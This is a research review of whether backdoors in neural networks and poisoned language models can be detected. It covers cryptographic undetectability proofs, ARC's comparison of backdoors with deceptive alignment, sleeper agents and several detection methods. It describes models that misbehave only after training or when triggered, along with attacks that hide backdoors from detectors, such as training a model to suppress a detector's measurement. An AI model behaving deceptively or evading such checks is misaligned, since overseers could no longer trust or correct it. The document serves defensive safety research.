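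Choudhary and colleagues start from a finished network and change only its last layers. As in the ReLU network of 2022, the altered weights vary slightly more along a secret direction with few nonzero entries, and random noise hides the change. They prove that telling this network from one that received only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting such a direction. The proof covers several layers and every efficient inspector, including one who knows the method. But it shows only that the inspector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider. Nobody knows how fast it shrinks, and existing algorithms for sparse PCA already give the inspector a more than negligible advantage.

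Across nine combinations of network and data set, the average share of triggers that worked ranged from 61% to 99.6%. Each trigger could change a pixel value by up to 24/255. Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12. Because each comparison involved only ten backdoored networks and ten noisy ones, a detector that flagged 30% of them at random would have a mean advantage of about 0.16, so the published detectors may well have been useless.

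Simply measuring accuracy works better as a test. The noise alone leaves ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 86.8%, while the backdoor lowers it to 78.3% on average. Judging by the reported spread, an inspector who flagged every such network below 85% would have an advantage of roughly 0.9. The theorem covers inspectors who can measure accuracy, so it evidently gives no protection at this size. However, a customer who didn't know what accuracy to expect couldn't use this test. The vision transformer also loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

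Further training on a little clean data had mixed effects. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer's backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time after twenty passes through the data, while the success rate of ResNet-18's backdoor fell from 93.5% to 40.3%. Accuracy on ordinary images usually recovered quickly, which could persuade a customer that the network was now safe.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their backdoor is undetectable. Its secret direction is the one that separates two classes, such as deer and horses, inside the trained network. An inspector can estimate this direction because ten classes give only 90 ordered pairs to try, whereas a random sparse direction has far too many possibilities. Eggen and colleagues accept this, but argue that trained weights are naturally strong in some directions, so a customer with no clean network for comparison cannot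 tell whether someone has amplified one of them. They also assume that the customer cannot train comparison networks, so their conjecture would not cover a bank that trained a few.

The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes, including blood cells, skin lesions and tissue types. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, found none of the backdoors. Pruning the network, clipping its weights or adding noise to them, with accuracy allowed to fall by no more than 5%, left between 35% and 100% of triggers working. Averaged over the 16 pairs, the triggers worked 93% of the time on the backdoored networks and 53% on the clean ones. For one pair of tissue types, the figures were 100% and 96%, so the attacker gained almost nothing by changing the weights.

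### What "clean" means for a pre-trained network

The training procedure for random Fourier features specifies the honest distribution, because the first layer consists of independent Gaussian numbers. Nobody can write down the corresponding distribution for a network trained for many thousands of steps. One can sample from it by repeating the training, but the customer wanted to avoid that expense.

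This also rules out the kind of proof that works for a random first layer, where vectors of pure noise give a clean network. Trained weights are not pure noise, so Choudhary and colleagues add the vectors to the trained weights. When the vectors are pure noise, the result is the trained network plus noise, which they use as their standard for a clean network.

They justify it by defining "clean" in terms of behaviour. If a network is clean, so is every network that gives the same answers, and a detector that rejects its noisy version raises a false alarm. They prove the noise rarely changes the answer on ordinary images, and in their tests the two versions agreed on 97.2% to almost 100% of images. The argument is weaker for images that contain a trigger. The proof assumes the original network is confident about nearly all ordinary images but makes no such assumption about altered ones, and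 the experiments tried only the triggers made for the backdoored network.

Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the noisy network. The same objection applies to the theorem about obfuscated networks. It matters to a bank, which can refuse anything unusual. If the supplier started from a public model, the bank can subtract the public weights from the delivered ones and see that someone has added noise in certain places. The bank cannot tell whether the noise hides a backdoor, but it can ask why the noise is there. It would sometimes reject a harmless noisy network, but honest suppliers have little reason to deliver one. If the supplier trained the model privately, the bank has no public weights to subtract, and nobody has shown whether an efficient test could then detect the noise.

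For a deep, pre-trained classifier, nobody has yet proved that a backdoored network is indistinguishable from the networks that honest training produces. But an inspector who doesn't know the distribution of honestly trained networks can't easily calibrate a detector either.

### A model that behaves well only in training

The second question matters to ARC because ARC compares deceptive alignment to a backdoor. The original network corresponds to a model that behaves well everywhere, and the backdoored network corresponds to one that behaves well only until its input contains a clue that training is over. Nobody plants this behaviour, so the training process plays the role of the attacker. ARC acknowledges that an attacker without constraints always wins, but that any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

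ARC draws four conclusions, in which the worst case means that training hides the behaviour as well as the cleverest attacker could:

1. In the worst case, no efficient method can tell from the finished model alone whether it is deceptively aligned.
2. In practice, it may be possible to notice when a particular input sets off the deceptive behaviour, or to change the model so that it is no longer deceptive. Both would use regularisation, meaning methods that favour more normal functions. Retraining and voting is an example.
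3. In the worst case, recognising such an input is also computationally infeasible.
4. Information about how the model was trained might make recognition feasible even in the worst case.

The argument for the second conclusion starts promisingly. Retraining and voting can work if the two models disagree rarely enough. For neural networks, the fraction of inputs on which they disagree must be much smaller than roughly one divided by the number of parameters. Deceptive behaviour probably has to be at least this rare to survive training. If a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion examples and misbehaved on one input in a million, it would misbehave about a thousand times during training, and training would remove the behaviour.

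ARC nevertheless doubts that the defence would work against deceptive models, because a deceptive model chooses when to misbehave by reasoning carefully about its situation rather than at random. A model retrained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. Regularisation could even make deception more likely, because the reasoning that leads to it may be simpler and more general than the alternatives.

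The definition of undetectability doesn't transfer directly to realistic training, because it compares networks from Train with networks from Backdoor, and here there is only Train. One would have to divide Train's networks into deceptive and well-behaved ones and ask whether an efficient inspector can tell them apart. None of the theorems covers that comparison. There is also no keyholder, so the trigger has to be something that occurs in the world after training and that testers cannot convincingly fake. Faking it might be difficult for ordinary reasons, such as the resources needed to simulate months of real use, in which case the model needs no cryptography.

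### What gradient descent can learn

The cosine backdoor of 2022 will not arise by chance alone. In the example with 1,200 units, the surprise accounting gives a probability of around $2^{-6600}$ that an honest random first layer contains a backdoor key. The signature backdoor would have to arise during training, but training does not push the weights towards checking for a valid signature if no training example contains one.

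Even with suitable examples, gradient descent is bad at learning functions of this kind. The simplest case is a parity. Write $\chi_S(x)$ for the product of the input values in a set $S$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose we train a network $h_w$ to predict it by reducing the average squared error. The only part of the gradient that depends on which set is correct is

$$-2\,\mathbf E_x\!\left[\chi_S(x)\,\frac{\partial h_w(x)}{\partial w}\right].$$

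This measures how strongly the parity correlates with $\partial h_w/\partial w$, the effect of changing the weight $w$. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of these correlations over all $2^n$ possible sets add up to the average square of $\partial h_w/\partial w$. If that average is at most 1, a typical correlation is at most $2^{-n/2}$. With 50 input values, this is about $3\times10^{-8}$. Distinguishing a correlation that small from sampling noise would take around $10^{15}$ examples, and a small rounding error can also hide it.

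The calculation shows that most parities are hard for a given network to learn, but some particular parity might still be easy. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that gradient descent with small random perturbations fails on every fixed parity above some minimal size. The same parities are easy to learn with ordinary linear algebra, so gradient descent can fail to learn a function that is not cryptographically hard.

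*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) studies similar limits for classes of functions in which any two members are almost independent. It describes its results as particularly relevant to encryption based on Learning With Errors (LWE), and finds that changing the network's architecture does not remove the difficulty. Pseudorandom functions are even harder to learn. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that no efficient learner can learn them, whatever form its hypothesis takes. Anyone who could predict such a function's outputs from examples would have shown that the function is not pseudorandom.

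Language models in Kaneko's experiments failed to learn a trigger rule resembling LWE, which agrees with the theory. But these limits apply only to LWE problems that are large enough, as the AI-powered attacks by Saxena and colleagues show.

These results concern learning a secret that someone else chose. A deceptive model would not have to match a function fixed in advance, and could use as its trigger any condition that testers fail to reproduce. An AI agent that can run code could check a signature with an ordinary program, without a verifier in its weights. The learnability results make it unlikely that training would build a cryptographic backdoor by accident, but they don't rule out behaviour that is hard to find for other reasons.

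### Hardness that nobody designed

ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated, punctured function in its impossibility proof. It considers an informally "punctured and obfuscated" trained network much more plausible. Researchers still struggle to explain how most trained networks work, even though nobody set out to obfuscate them. In practice, every inspector might miss an exception in such a network, even if some efficient method could find it in principle.

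Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that natural networks can have cryptographic properties that nobody put there. This is surprising because cryptography normally depends on exact arithmetic in rigid structures, which is hard to express in a network trained on noisy data, and small changes usually destroy its security. But the random compressing layers in their construction have cryptographic hardness by nature, whether or not anyone plants a backdoor.

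Such a layer hides collisions, though, which are quite different from a deceptive plan. The network doesn't detect the colliding inputs or treat them specially, and there is no reason to expect training to connect them to harmful behaviour. Deceptive alignment would need a condition that the model can detect and act on but an inspector cannot find. Hard-to-find collisions can occur naturally in random layers, but nobody has shown that training can turn them into a trigger.

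The learned directions of Eggen and colleagues are closer to a natural backdoor. Eggen and colleagues argue that every trained classifier contains directions an attacker can exploit, so an attacker only has to identify one. The high success rates on clean networks support this. But anyone with the network can look for these directions, which makes them an ordinary adversarial vulnerability rather than a hidden one.

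### Backdoors that language models learn from data

Data poisoning lies between the two questions, because an attacker chooses some of the training examples and ordinary training does the rest. The resulting backdoors can survive standard safety training, as Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 with "sleeper agents", language models they had trained to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. But nobody has proved that backdoors planted by poisoning are hard to detect.

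Backdoors learned in training are also far less precise than cryptographic ones, which a signature with even one wrong bit would not activate. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested incomplete versions of a five-token trigger, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Larger models also responded to partial triggers, to varying degrees.

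In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that triggers based on meaning were similarly imprecise. They trained one model to stop refusing requests when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden under various names, but it also stopped refusing when the prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests. This imprecision helps a defender, who can expose the backdoor without finding the exact trigger. It also suggests that gradient descent tends to learn broad associations instead of exact checks, at least in the quick fine-tuning used in these experiments.

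### Detecting poisoned language models

Poisoned models also tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that uses this. The scanner prompts a model with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. It searches them for recurring strings, then tests which strings change the model's attention patterns and make its output unusually predictable. The person running the scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour.

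According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed bad output and none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. These results are strong, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Hughes and colleagues point out that the method assumes the trigger is a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. The method also depends on the model leaking its training data.

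The *ToxScreen* benchmark contains about 800 poisoned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In its tests, the defender has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. Instead they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even without a backdoor. A simple look-up did better by trying about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, and ranking them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Because the experimenters had put the trigger on the list, this tests only whether a defender could recognise it among candidates. A real defender would first have to think of it, which is much harder for a long phrase.

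Ranking first also meant little in some cases. In one model, 97% of the random candidates produced the bad behaviour, so the trigger hardly stood out. Hughes and colleagues treat such general weakness as a warning sign in itself. They could separate many triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how a candidate changes the link between the model's behaviour and its weights. In an earlier summary of the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a method of this kind recovered 42% of triggers.

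The same summary argues that a defender has to know the attacker's goal. A language model that answers in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish" is doing something mechanically similar to a backdoor. Every capable model has countless such switches, and only a judgement about which behaviour is harmful separates them from planted backdoors. This makes it hard to define a "clean" language model, even in terms of behaviour.

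*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) most directly tests whether weights reveal a poisoned backdoor. The auditor has the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it. Without running the suspect model, the method calculates how strongly fine-tuning changed its early layers in relation to each token in the vocabulary, then compares the result with the clean versions. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values still left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the method detects a trace of the trigger rather than the backdoor's mechanism.

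Khilar also built two attacks that defeat the method. One kept the change out of the layers the method examines and disguised those layers, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16. The other trained the model to keep the method's own measurement low. Recovery fell to zero in all eight models trained this way, while the backdoor worked every time and accuracy did not change. The trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but the method's overall ranking no longer identified it. Attacks and detectors commonly adapt to each other in this way, and a better detector might defeat these attacks.

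Hiding a backdoor from many detectors at once can weaken the backdoor and make the model less capable. Hughes and colleagues tried to keep a poisoned model's internal activity on ordinary prompts close to a clean model's. Backdoors that changed the tone of an answer often survived. For backdoors that removed refusals, the average success rate was about 9%, compared with 39% under normal poisoning, and models with eight billion parameters lost roughly half their general ability. These losses depended heavily on the behaviour and the model, so they offer no general protection.

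Other detectors examine a model's internal activity as it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features extracted from this activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for the general theme of a hidden behaviour. For a sleeper agent with the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT", the method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". These phrases did not set off the backdoor, but an auditor could use them to decide where to look.

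Several of these methods depend on clues that deceptive alignment might not leave. If nobody poisoned the data, the model has no poisoned examples to leak, and there may be no short trigger phrase. Khilar's comparison also needs clean versions of the same model, which nobody would have if ordinary training tended to produce deception. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity may work better for detecting deceptive alignment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes tests on sleeper agents in which such classifiers ranked a case of imminent misbehaviour above a normal one more than 99% of the time. Some used only generic pairs of contrasting statements without the trigger. But researchers had deliberately trained these models to misbehave on cue, and a model that became deceptive by itself might represent its intentions differently.
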